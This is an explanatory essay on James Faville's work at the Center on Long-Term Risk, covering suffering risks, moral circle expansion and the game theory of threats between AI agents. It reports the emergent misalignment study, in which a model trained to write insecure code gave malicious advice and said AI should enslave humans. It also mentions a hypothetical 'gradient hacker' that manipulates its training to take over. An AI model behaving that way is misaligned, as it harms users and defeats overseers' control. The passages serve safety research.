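# James Faville's fellowship and research at the Center on Long-Term Risk

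## Faville's roles at the Center on Long-Term Risk and what the Center studies

James Faville researches the worst outcomes that advanced artificial intelligence could cause. According to the *Team* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Faville studied linguistics at Haverford College, came to CLR as a summer research fellow in 2022, later did community building there, and is now a Research Affiliate. CLR is a small UK charity that researches how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. It began as a student group in Switzerland, operated for some years as the Foundational Research Institute, and became an independent charity at the end of 2021.

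### Suffering risks and the three programmes of 2022

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) focuses on s-risks, short for "risks of astronomical suffering", a term its researchers coined in 2016. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering expected in the future anyway. A catastrophe can therefore be terrible by any historical standard and still not qualify. Extinction is also distinct from an s-risk, since an empty world contains no suffering. CLR worries about a future in which a large share of sentient beings live in misery with no way out, and its staff think AI powerful enough to transform society is the most likely cause.

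Some s-risks are incidental, meaning that the suffering is a by-product of something else an agent wants. For example, a superintelligent system might run huge numbers of internal processes that can suffer, without caring whether they do. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) gives the examples of conflict between AI systems and malevolent actors who control such systems. The two kinds call for different remedies. Greater concern for the minds involved would tend to reduce by-product suffering, but it may do nothing against a threat, which works because the target cares about the victims. CLR prioritizes agential risks.

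In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had three research programmes. Most of the effort went into the one on AI conflict, which was about how to keep AI systems out of catastrophic fights with one another. The second was on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that by acting on the values of distant agents we make it more likely that agents like us elsewhere act on ours. The third, s-risk macrostrategy, was the search for causes and considerations that CLR might have overlooked.

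A group of seven led by Jesse Clifton worked on conflict. They studied how to make threats less damaging, keep AI systems from developing a preference for conflict, and prevent commitment races, in which agents rush to make binding commitments before their rivals do. Three other researchers, Emery Cooper, Daniel Kokotajlo and Tristan Cook, worked on ECL, decision theory, forecasting and models of how fast to spend money on AI safety. The two programmes overlapped. If the ECL argument holds, an altruist should pursue a compromise among the values of many agents across the universe, so it is very important that even a well-aligned AI can cooperate with agents who have different goals.

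By the end of 2022, CLR had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and its staff had taken voluntary pay cuts to make its reserves last six months.

### From summer fellow to Research Affiliate

The evidence for Faville's fellowship is a footnote in that annual review, where Center on Long-Term Risk staff name the nine fellows of 2022. The others were Alan Chan, David Udell, Hjalmar Wijk, Mia Taylor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Nisan Stiennon, Quratul Zainab and Sylvester Kollin.

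The fellowship lasts two months, usually in the London office between June and September. Each fellow works on a research question under a supervisor, who is normally a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and sometimes an outside expert. On the *Summer Research Fellowship* page, the organisers describe its main purpose as career development. They want fellows to learn about s-risks, find out whether research suits them and improve their skills. Research results are welcome but secondary, and some past fellows did not start their main project until more than a month in. CLR also recruits through the fellowship, and most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been fellows first. Taylor, who was in Faville's cohort, joined the staff straight away.

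There is no public record of what Faville worked on that summer. The subject does not appear in the annual review or Faville's forum profiles, and CLR's list of published fellowship projects has no entry for Faville. Little can be concluded from that absence, because the list has only seven entries, none by anyone from the 2022 cohort, and omits even the two posts on decision theory that Kollin published in the context of the fellowship. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, none under Faville's name, though some entries show no author.

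The main source for the years after 2022 is Faville's own account. In a LessWrong profile from about late 2024, Faville reports working as a community associate at CLR and as an independent s-risk researcher, and having earlier been a scholar in the multipolar stream of SERI MATS 4.1. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and "multipolar" refers to scenarios with several powerful AI systems. Faville also lists internships at the Center for Reducing Suffering, another group that works on s-risks, and at two animal organisations, Wild Animal Initiative and Animal Charity Evaluators. Two of the internships produced draft reports, one on animal advocacy with a view to the long-term future and one on helping artificial sentience. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Faville offered to share the drafts with people doing relevant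 work and said they still needed editing.

Faville later left the community post and continued as an independent researcher, then returned to CLR through the Research Affiliates programme, which opened in June 2026 and had four members by November. Affiliates are employees on renewable one-year contracts, full-time or part-time. They normally meet a research manager every week and submit a report each quarter. They choose their own research direction, so even Faville's current writing need not express CLR's position. CLR staff describe Faville's subject as "deconfusion research in acausal interactions and AI conflict". Deconfusion means getting concepts clear enough to reason with, and acausal interactions are dealings between agents that cannot affect each other physically.

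On the forum profiles, Faville lists research interests in AI alignment, animal advocacy from a longtermist perspective (one that gives great weight to the far future), acausal interactions, artificial sentience, commitment races, s-risks and updatelessness.

The last of these is easiest to explain through a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would have paid the $100 on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so a player who takes the result as given will refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

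An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, in this case how the coin fell, so it pays. Paying is right *ex ante* (judged before the facts are known), although it loses money *ex post* (judged after). If the predictor is equally accurate for players who would pay and players who would refuse, paying is the better policy whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.5 per cent.

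The hard part is deciding which facts an agent should ignore and how it should handle possibilities it never thought of. Nicolas Macé, Clifton and Kollin addressed the second problem for CLR in a 2023 post, "Open-minded updatelessness".

### The Foundations Course and the S-Risk Seminars

Faville's most visible work as community associate was posting the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* on the EA Forum in November 2024. They gave their own address at CLR for questions. The two programmes replaced an introductory fellowship, which had taken two groups of seven in early 2022.

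The Foundations Course covered how transformative AI might be involved in creating large amounts of suffering. Its topics were CLR's priority areas at the time: safety in settings with many AI agents, AI governance, epistemology, malevolent or fanatical actors, and macrostrategy. CLR wanted participants who were seriously considering a career in one of these areas or already worked in a neighbouring field such as AI alignment, and who had spent less than about ten hours talking with CLR about s-risks. The course ran for two weeks from 9 December 2024 and, after a two-week break, for two more from 6 January 2025. People who could not join the group calls could probably take the core programme in their own time.

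CLR intended the seminars for people who had finished the course or already had equivalent knowledge. The seminars were to be more technical, and likely topics included AI governance with s-risks in mind, malevolence and fanaticism, and game-theoretic ways of limiting AI conflict. CLR had not yet chosen a format and was considering running them over three to six weeks or intensively over a few days.

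One reader asked whether the Center for Reducing Suffering's introductory fellowship would be enough preparation to go straight to the seminars. Faville, who had interned at that organisation and was on CLR's staff, answered that it would not, because it does not cover some of CLR's priority risks in enough detail. They called the two programmes "pretty complementary" because the other fellowship gives a broad overview of s-risks and the reasons for caring about them, while CLR's course spends most of its time on a few specific risks.

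The Center on Long-Term Risk soon scaled back these plans. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that staff completed the first round of the course, then gave community building a lower priority after several departures. It does not mention a seminar. For a time, the Center stated on its *CLR Foundations Course* page that it planned no further round in the near term. The current successor is the *CLR Fundamentals Program*, an online course of about five hours a week that started on 20 November 2026, with much the same audience and an updated list of topics.

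### Why much of the research stays private

Small courses suit the Center on Long-Term Risk because it is wary of publicity. Its staff wrote in 2022 that much of their research remains unpublished because they "consider raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful", and that this makes an informative public review of their progress difficult. The same review also mentions a large number of ideas that were unpublished simply because Cooper and Kokotajlo had not written them up. A year later Clifton, by then executive director, reported that most of the work on commitment races was non-public and that the team had built up "research debt", which it hoped to clear by turning internal results into documents it could share.

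Faville defended caution in a comment on *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an EA Forum post in favour of talking openly about s-risks. The post argued that threatening people with torment is an ancient idea that drug cartels and authoritarian regimes use routinely, so a superintelligent AI would learn it from the rest of its training data whatever s-risk researchers did. It also argued that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve a complex problem.

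Faville granted that these arguments have merit but found them neither new nor decisive. They said it was unclear whether more open discussion would be good or bad on balance, and recommended keeping to roughly the current level of caution. They objected more strongly to the manner of the post. Faville thought it was "likely quite unilateralist" to argue in a public and attention-grabbing way for relaxing about a possible information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. They recommended first talking privately with people who are more worried, then finding out how opinion is spread, and then considering whether the unilateralist's curse applies. The curse arises when any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member acts even if most of the others think it harmful. Faville suggested withdrawing the post until its author had more feedback, because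 silence is much easier to reverse than publication. They also argued that public debate on such questions leans towards openness, because the cautious side cannot explain its reasons without revealing some of what it wants to keep quiet.

The point about reversibility is a good one for a specific new idea, but it is weaker for the general idea that an AI might threaten to cause suffering, which CLR has had on its website since at least 2018. Faville's comment also doesn't mention that a sceptic who goes to the worried researchers in private hears their reasons but cannot share them, so outsiders cannot check whether the worry is sound or whether the research is any good.

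Donors face the same difficulty. CLR supported its 2022 appeal with testimonials from people who knew its work well, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was glad that someone was doing the work, but he had seen only "small amounts of legible-to-me progress" and thought some of the effort went into obvious dead ends. Secrecy may still be right in particular cases, but it makes the public depend on the judgement of a few insiders and gives them nothing to assess from Faville's own fellowship project.

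### The turn to language models

Part of CLR's research has since become much easier to inspect. In its *2025 Plans*, CLR planned to put most of its research effort into an "externally legible" programme of experiments on large language models. The staff reasoned that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, and that CLR needed expertise and a reputation there. The conflict group had already begun to evaluate language models in 2022, and Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* had proposed tests for properties that make an AI system more likely to end up in catastrophic conflict.

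CLR has since replaced that agenda with its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which focuses more on understanding and steering how such properties emerge than on measuring them. It also covers motives for creating suffering that are unrelated to conflict. A persona is a stable character that a model takes on, and CLR worries that a model could take on a spiteful or sadistic one.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which CLR researchers helped discover. The team trained a model on one narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it about unrelated matters. Its answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, and up to half of some models' answers were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

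CLR then led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. The researchers add an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted trait to each training example, and remove it after training. In a toy version, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English afterwards.

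According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its empirical team has decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, and six of the eight 2026 fellows are working on that agenda. CLR's other main agenda is conceptual research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. CLR says its capacity for this research is very limited. These two agendas cover most of its current work, and ECL no longer has its own programme. As an affiliate, Faville studies acausal interactions and AI conflict, continuing two of CLR's three programmes from 2022. CLR created the affiliate scheme partly for research outside its current focus.

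## Worst-case outcomes and the meaning of "moral circle"

Faville's research on AI conflict reflects their view that preventing s-risks should come first. Many people in AI safety instead prioritize preventing existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Faville gave their main reason for putting s-risks first in a LessWrong comment, not in a CLR publication.

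### Why the worst outcomes come first

The comment replies to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post that distinguishes several reasons for assuming things will go badly. One reason concerns where effort makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, p, falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent. A little progress therefore cuts the risk about 25 times as much when p is 50 per cent. On this reasoning, optimists should prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and pessimists should prepare for better ones.

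Faville pointed out that the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. The value of a piece of work depends on how much it changes the chance of a failure, multiplied by how bad that failure would be. If, for illustration, catastrophe in the 1 per cent world were 100 times as bad as in the 50 per cent world, the same progress would prevent about four times as much expected harm in the 1 per cent world, even though it barely changes the probability of catastrophe there. Faville called this consideration "the main reason" they prioritise s-risks over ordinary existential risk from AI.

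Faville's own example was misuse. If making an AI follow its user's intentions turns out to be easy, accidents become less likely but malicious users become more dangerous. More work on following intentions could then even do harm, so Faville suggested techniques that favour widely endorsed values over the wishes of whoever deploys the system. They added that they did not think failure would be worse in worlds where alignment is easy.

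Rare outcomes can also become likely through repetition. Faville imagined developers who keep repeating similar training runs, each with a tiny chance of producing a model that manipulates its own training (a "gradient hacker") and is capable of taking over. If the chance were one in a thousand per run, the chance of getting at least one such model in a thousand runs would be about 63 per cent.

Faville would limit this multiplication, using worst-case assumptions for rare dangers only "as long as the risk of finding one isn't Pascalian". "Pascalian" refers to Pascal's wager and describes cases in which a tiny probability dominates a decision because the stakes are enormous. Faville did not specify how small a probability would be too small.

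In another comment, they applied the same idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises Yudkowsky as thinking that humanity is very likely doomed but should still maximise its log odds of survival. Faville replied that some alignment failures would be far more horrible than others, so the more pessimistic people are about success, the more they should try to make failure less bad. They recommended research on priorities in worst-case AI safety, which Tobias Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018) describes as the search for measures that reduce the risk of particularly bad outcomes.

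These comments explain how to compare the two kinds of risk but don't include an estimate of how likely s-risks are. People who expect a surviving humanity to create vast amounts of happiness will think the stakes of extinction are astronomical too. Terrible futures may also be a very small fraction of possible futures, since an AI with more or less arbitrary goals would probably fill the universe with things that cannot suffer. This last objection is weaker for agential s-risks, because in those cases an agent intends to cause suffering.

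### Five choices in defining a moral circle

A moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral consideration. Some effective altruists want to expand humanity's circle to include all sentient life, hoping that future decision-makers will then treat animals and artificial minds well. Faville examined this idea in their longest public piece, *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, which grew out of a short talk at EA NYC, a New York effective altruism group. They wrote most of it in 2022 and published it in 2023 or later without much more polishing because they considered other projects more important. Faville credited a grant from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a stay at the residence CEEALAR and a blog-writing day at CLR, but the piece is a personal forum post, not a CLR report.

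The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the image of the moral circle in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), drawing on the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky. Faville objects that concern for some groups, such as ancestors, has shrunk in many places, that no single scale of distance fits all beings, that greater concern for one group may do little for another, and that nothing guarantees the circle will keep growing. Faville would prefer to use the term less and talk about specific effects of advocacy, but expects others to keep using it and so sets out five choices that anyone defining it has to make.

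The first question is whether attitudes or behaviours determine who is in the moral circle. John thinks animals' interests don't matter, but he is vegan because he believes cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals' interests do matter, but she eats meat because giving it up is too much effort or other good causes seem more urgent. Mary's circle includes animals if attitudes count, and John's does if behaviour counts. Susan cares about animals but supports factory farming because she thinks existence is always better than non-existence and farming brings more animals into being. Faville thinks she is badly wrong about what is good for animals, but they are still in her circle, since the term describes how much someone cares and not whether that concern does any good.

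The second choice is between impartial and partial concern. Someone who believes that hens matter may still buy cheap eggs because they fall short of their own standards, think human interests outweigh those of hens, or think they owe more to themselves and their family. A definition based on attitudes disregards the gap between standards and conduct. An impartial version also sets aside special duties to oneself or one's family, and Faville tentatively considers it more useful for thinking about the long-term future. Faville also rejects extra "moral weights" for particular species. An animal that feels a painful stimulus more intensely than another has a greater interest in avoiding it, but once that difference is accounted for, equal interests should count equally.

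Inclusion can also be binary or graded. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* had already observed that a person may think two beings worthy of concern without giving them the same amount. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, lets people place entities in an inner circle, an outer circle or the fringes of concern. Faville prefers a graded measure because advocates could easily pick an uninformative threshold and misjudge their progress, though a yes or no might be enough for a very rich future, where even slight concern could secure a group's welfare at almost no cost.

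The last two choices arise when the circle belongs to a group. An aggregative definition depends only on the members' individual circles, while a non-aggregative one can include laws, films or the number of animals on farms. Faville is very unsure which is better and would look at both kinds of evidence. Researchers who aggregate must also decide whether to give influential people more weight. Faville expects influence to vary widely but would usually report the attitudes of groups such as software engineers or regulators separately, which is easier to interpret than a weighted average.

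Faville thinks only sentient beings are proper objects of moral concern. Even so, they would let a definition of "moral circle" cover ecosystems, nations, deities and works of art, because many people care about these for their own sake.

### Present attitudes and future behaviour

The full title of an earlier draft, *The hidden complexities of "moral circles"*, includes the phrase "a theory of change for longtermist MCE" (moral circle expansion). The theory is an argument that advocates who want to help beings in the far future gain more from changing people's attitudes than from changing their behaviour. Faville says they are "not very confident" in any of its steps.

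The argument starts from the claim that, of the things advocates can affect, the behaviour of future decision-makers matters most to future welfare. These decision-makers could be ordinary voters and consumers, a small elite or AI systems. Faville names three exceptions:

- Present actions may determine whether there are any future decision-makers or moral patients at all. If reducing existential risk were extremely good for animals, it should take priority over persuading people to care about them.
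- Some interventions could last without anyone to maintain them, such as gene drives that alter wild populations or measures to stop life spreading to other planets. An unaligned AI would probably undo them or make them irrelevant.
- Attempts to influence future decision-makers might fail, or might do harm by default.

In discussing whether advocacy could fail, Faville cites the antislavery movement as evidence that advocates can change values broadly and for a long time. They also model changing values as a random walk, in which raising the initial level of concern by k raises the expected level by k at every later step, for a total of tk over t steps. This is correct for a pure random walk, but the benefit fades if values tend to drift back towards some earlier norm. Faville raises a different danger, that strong initial concern could make things worse if values later flip.

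The next premise is that attitudes will be the main influence on how future decision-makers behave. Knowledge and circumstances also affect behaviour, but Faville expects future decision-makers to know more and have more control over their circumstances. Faville sees a stable totalitarian state that controls information as the most plausible exception.

Faville then argues that present attitudes shape future attitudes more than present behaviour does. An AI built to follow humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected carefully, would probably give more weight to how people wish they behaved than to how they behave. A world government or advanced brainwashing might also cause value lock-in, which makes later changes in values very hard or impossible, and these too seem likelier to fix attitudes than habits. However, people often adjust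 their beliefs to excuse their habits, and they value traditions, so new attitudes may not survive for long if people carry on eating meat.

This third premise is the least secure. Psychologists have studied how meat-eaters adjust their beliefs, but the main argument for focusing on attitudes depends on a particular, speculative design for AI. If an AI learned its values from what people do, present behaviour would matter more.

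Even if all three premises hold, they show only that changing attitudes has the greater potential benefit. Advocacy can also backfire, leaving the group it was meant to help worse off. Visible behaviour can provoke opponents. Faville weakly believes that American Republicans would be more likely to eat extra meat if most Democrats were conspicuously vegan than if Democrats merely expressed concern for animals. Changing attitudes can backfire in other ways. A public that cared more about animals but agreed with Susan might farm more of them, and people who care about wild animals might insist on leaving them alone even when the animals need help. Overall, Faville worries more about the risks of changing attitudes.

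Their list omits the danger that wider concern for animals could give blackmailers more ways to threaten people, since threats exploit what the target cares about.

Faville promised a fuller discussion of backfire in a sequel called "The AMS model of advocacy". The sequel had not appeared on Faville's EA Forum profile by about the end of 2024, when the profile listed two posts, the moral circles piece and the announcement of CLR's courses.

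### Preventing hatred

Faville also asks whether advocates should focus less on widening concern and more on preventing hatred and disgust. If hostility hurts a group more than goodwill helps it, an unweighted survey average can mislead. Faville therefore proposes scoring each person's attitude on a scale such as −3 to +3, multiplying the negative scores by a number greater than one, and averaging the results.

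In an illustrative group of five people, four score +1 and one scores −3. The ordinary average is 0.2, which looks mildly favourable. If negative scores count double, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and the average is −0.4. Any multiplier above four-thirds makes the average negative here, so the result depends on a number that nobody has measured and for which Faville does not propose a value.

They give three reasons to think hostility matters more. A good life requires many things to go right, while a single serious failure can make a life terrible. Very bad states may also be worse than good states are good. And if a group is going to do well by default, the main way left to help it is to stop people from harming it on purpose. For example, once better foods have replaced meat, large numbers of farmed animals might exist only because someone wanted them to.

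The post connects this to agential s-risks, which Faville considers much more concerning than incidental ones. People who hate a group might torment its members directly if individuals face few restrictions in the future. But Faville thinks they would more likely do the greatest harm by influencing the values of an AI that governs the world.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2013 that few influential agents in the future will want to harm others compared with the number who want to help. He suggested that people who deliberately try to shape the long-term future will tend to be altruists. Faville cites this as a contrary argument and does not try to refute it. The argument is less reassuring if a small hostile minority could do enormous damage. Faville made that point elsewhere, in a comment warning that small groups that refuse to extend concern to animals could cause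 astronomical suffering over a long enough period.

Faville is "very confident" that advocates should pay some attention to hostility, and finds it "somewhat plausible" that they should focus on it almost exclusively. In practice, Faville would have advocates avoid controversial tactics, keep animal rights from becoming a partisan cause, and do more friendly outreach to conservatives, poorer communities, communities of colour and the global South. Faville also suggests, more tentatively, that they campaign for institutional reforms instead of lifestyle changes, because asking people to change how they live can put them off. Faville admits that broad outreach may conflict with concentrating on the people most likely to influence powerful AI.

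### The values of AI developers

Those people might matter even if they fail to align their systems. Developers who care about animals and artificial minds might choose designs that are less likely to create suffering inside the AI. For example, one proposal for making an AI accept being switched off is to give it the reward it would have received had it kept running. Faville notes that calculating this reward might involve simulating the alternative in enough detail to create minds that suffer, though Faville does not consider this a large concern in itself. Such developers might also take more care to prevent conflict between AI systems.

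A chatbot's concern for animals could also backfire. The "Waluigi effect" is the conjecture that training a chatbot to have certain values makes it easier for a character with the opposite values to emerge. If the effect is real, a chatbot trained to care about animals might become especially hostile to them. In CLR's work on emergent misalignment, the researchers trained their model on harmful examples, so the work does not show that training for kindness produces cruelty.

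If alignment succeeds, developers could build their own values into an AI and lock them in indefinitely. Even developers who tried to remain neutral would have to decide whether an AI that extrapolates what humans want should also extrapolate what animals want. They would also have to decide whether to ask the AI, before deploying it, how animals and artificial minds would fare. If everyone had a powerful AI assistant, developers would have to decide whether the assistants could harm these beings on a user's orders.

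Faville remains sceptical that developers' moral attitudes will have an outsize influence on the far future. Faville would worry about aiming animal advocacy specifically at developers, and sees at most a modest reason to continue positive outreach in places where many developers live.

### Fish, dogs and digital minds

One reader, who worked in animal advocacy, objected that campaigners had based a strategy on a metaphor before anyone had shown that a moral circle is a consistent, measurable thing. Some people, for example, assume that fish welfare campaigns expand the circle and dog welfare campaigns do not. The reader proposed testing a more specific claim, such as whether advocacy for fish does more than advocacy for dogs to change how people later treat shrimp.

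Faville replied that most people see fish as little more than living objects, whereas many communities already accept that dogs' interests matter. Dogs suffer mainly because people fail to notice problems or act on them. If society became much better at acting on its present values, dogs would hopefully do well, but fish would not. Concern for fish is therefore urgent if lock-in fixes which species count, but less urgent if it fixes a general principle, such as caring about all sentient life, that would cover fish anyway. Faville called it debatable whether concern for one species spreads to others.

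Faville's reply gives a good reason to treat the two campaigns differently but does not show that moral circles can be measured. The reader agreed with the reasoning and repeated that specific hypotheses would be easier to evaluate. Faville also said they probably prioritize companion animals more than most effective altruists do, partly because advocacy for these animals seems less likely to backfire. Faville would still direct most additional money to farmed and wild animals.

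Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies moral circle expansion, is more enthusiastic about the strategy. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) call it a promising way to influence the far future. Anthis tentatively ranks it above alignment work meant to prevent extinction, arguing that the far future does not look very good on balance and that both society and effective altruists neglect moral circle expansion. Faville shares the concern for overlooked minds but puts more weight on backfire and hostility.

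Faville's shorter comments apply the same ideas to particular causes. Some date from when Faville still listed their position as summer research fellow. In one, they warned that former vegetarians may become effective opponents of animal advocacy, but took some comfort from a survey in which 37 per cent of former vegetarians were interested in trying again. In a summary of their two unpublished internship reports, Faville said that expanding concern for animals is more likely to become harder than easier, mainly because lock-in is plausible. They also expected that ending factory farming would reduce the risks of pandemics, climate change and food shortages.

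Faville thinks it would be very beneficial, if possible, to prevent the creation of sentient AI until society can ensure that it does not suffer greatly. They are more cautious about campaigning on its behalf, which they think can backfire more than campaigning for animals, but they think some interventions are probably good overall.

Faville worries about whole brain emulation, the copying of a person's mind onto a computer, for a related reason. Once digital minds exist, a sadist could easily create many copies in extreme suffering. Faville gives this risk the most weight and supports promising, non-confrontational efforts to slow the research, despite the appeal of digital immortality. They also doubt that digital people would be more trustworthy than biological ones, since copying errors and an unfamiliar environment could make digital people unpredictable.

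Another commenter argued that consciousness requires analog hardware, so digital minds could not suffer at all. Faville answered that this would change little, because people who wanted to create conscious minds could build analog computers. Faville acknowledged that the point could be important if artificial minds might transform the world before any other kind of AI did, since analog computers able to compete with digital ones would take time to develop. They were also wary of doing more research on consciousness to settle the question, because they expected such research to be slightly harmful at present.

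## Threats and commitments between rational agents

An agent that makes threats may end up causing suffering on purpose, and whether its threats succeed depends on what its targets do. A player can therefore gain by committing to an action that will look foolish when it is time to act. Faville asked what to call this kind of play in a LessWrong question, "How should I talk about optimal but not subgame-optimal play?" The question, which was not a CLR publication, probably dates from 2022, because it appears on his profile just after a comment on a post from April of that year.

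A subgame is the part of a game that remains from a given decision onwards. Faville called a strategy subgame-optimal if it is still best in every subgame, so a player following it always picks the action with the highest expected payoff at that point. Updateless agents instead stick to the plan that looked best at the start. An ordinary agent can do the same if it has some way to bind itself, so Faville wanted a term that was not tied to updatelessness.

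They considered nine pairs of terms. They liked the contrast between *ex ante* and *ex post* rationality because it shows when the player calculates the payoff, and because some scholars already used it. They worried that "subgame-suboptimal" would sound like a criticism. The one reader who answered asked for concrete examples and suggested "strategically sub-optimal". The reader also pointed out that once players can predict each other and commit in advance, the order of events no longer matches the order of decisions.

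### Splitting ten dollars

Faville's example was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) analyses a version in which the sum is $10. If offers are in whole dollars, a responder who decides only at the last step accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9.

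Now suppose the responder has committed to refusing anything below $9, and the proposer knows it. The proposer's best reply is to offer $9 and keep $1. The responder gains $8 from a commitment it would regret having to carry out. But if the proposer has already committed to offering $1, the responder refuses and both get nothing. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and sees no obvious way for either side to commit first.

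Yudkowsky's informal remedy is for a responder who thinks $5 is fair to accept a lower offer just rarely enough that the proposer would do better to offer $5. Accepting every offer would invite offers of $1, while refusing every unfair one could leave two players with nothing because their ideas of fairness differed by a cent. An offer of $4 leaves $6 for the proposer, who would break even with a fair split if the responder accepted five times in six. By accepting slightly less often, about 83 per cent of the time, the responder keeps the proposer's expected gain just under $5 and can still expect about $3.30. If the offer is $1, the responder should accept less than five times in nine.

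People in experiments do something similar but harsher. In one set of results Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted $5 in 96 per cent of cases, $4 in 79 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. A proposer could therefore expect to get $4.80 on average from a fair offer, $4.74 from offering $4 and $1.80 from offering $1.

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) extended the remedy to threats, using the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. If they crash, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair result. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then averages only 1.85 and would have done better to agree to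 the coin toss.

Samin concludes that smart agents will rarely threaten one another. Even with the remedy, there is a 3 per cent chance of a crash whenever someone makes the commitment anyway, which is a high risk if the threat is to cause enormous suffering. The remedy also deters only agents who take it into account.

### Faville's objection

While working at CLR, Faville took up this last weakness in a comment on Samin's post. Faville argued that updatelessness and Yudkowsky's remedy may not prevent threats, because the target and the threatener face much the same choice of whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. A target gains from refusing regardless of the threatener's strategy if threateners notice and hold back, but a threatener likewise gains from threatening regardless of the target's strategy if targets notice and give in. If both adopt such policies, the target refuses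 and the threatener carries out the threat.

Faville gave three examples of strategies that do not depend on the other side's:

- refusing all threats, whatever the reason for them;
- refusing threats as often as Yudkowsky's remedy prescribes, whatever the reason for them;
- making threats whatever the target's policy on refusal, when the target has an incentive to give in.

A target with a dependent strategy might refuse more often when the threatener accurately predicted its response before deciding whether to make the threat, and less often when the threatener predicted it badly or not at all. This avoids some pointless fights with threateners the target could not have deterred, but it also gives threateners an incentive not to predict its response accurately.

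One of Yudkowsky's own calculations shows why a proposer might ignore the responder's policy. Suppose most responders have a 70 per cent chance of accepting $3, so that offering it earns the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" with a 90 per cent chance of accepting, a proposer who cannot tell which responders are doves does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to refuse low offers more often. But a threatener who expects to meet many doves may keep threatening however firm a particular target is.

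A reader of Samin's post pointed out that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down the road, so agents have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that a rational agent swerves for natural boulders but not for boulders made to exploit swerving, even if the maker didn't predict that agent in particular. This policy is clear, but it is one of Faville's non-dependent strategies, and a threatener can be just as stubborn.

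Faville accepted that something might break the symmetry in the targets' favour, such as cooperation between targets. This is plausible, since each refusal helps to deter threats against everyone else. However, the targets would have to agree on a policy, perhaps without ever having met, and a target facing a terrible loss would be tempted to give in. Faville said that something could also break the symmetry in favour of threats, but did not give an example.

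One candidate is a difference in how bad the two sides consider conflict. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), which Faville cites, CLR researcher Anthony DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that does not consider conflict very bad and is confident that a well-meaning AI will back down. DiGiovanni doubts this confidence would be justified. A wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones, so aggressive demands are riskier, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

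The objection therefore shows that Yudkowsky's remedy works only if threateners choose to respond to it, not that threats will be common. Faville was not convinced that the arguments for optimism are strong enough to make work on preventing threats unimportant, and added that this problem motivates much of CLR's research.

### Commitment races

In an overview of its work on conflict, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists incompatible commitments as one of five possible causes of fights between intelligent agents. The others are private information about strength or resolve, an inability to make binding promises, mistakes in observing what others have done, and a lack of interest in agreement or even a wish to do harm. The overview also describes an experiment by Julian Stastny and colleagues with learning algorithms that cooperate well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious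 cooperative outcome. When the researchers trained the players separately and put them in games with several cooperative outcomes, each better for one player, the players often ended up with results worse for both.

A commitment race can produce the same failure between much more capable agents. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, bringing the total to 120 per cent. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but a rival who knew this would have a reason to ask for more.

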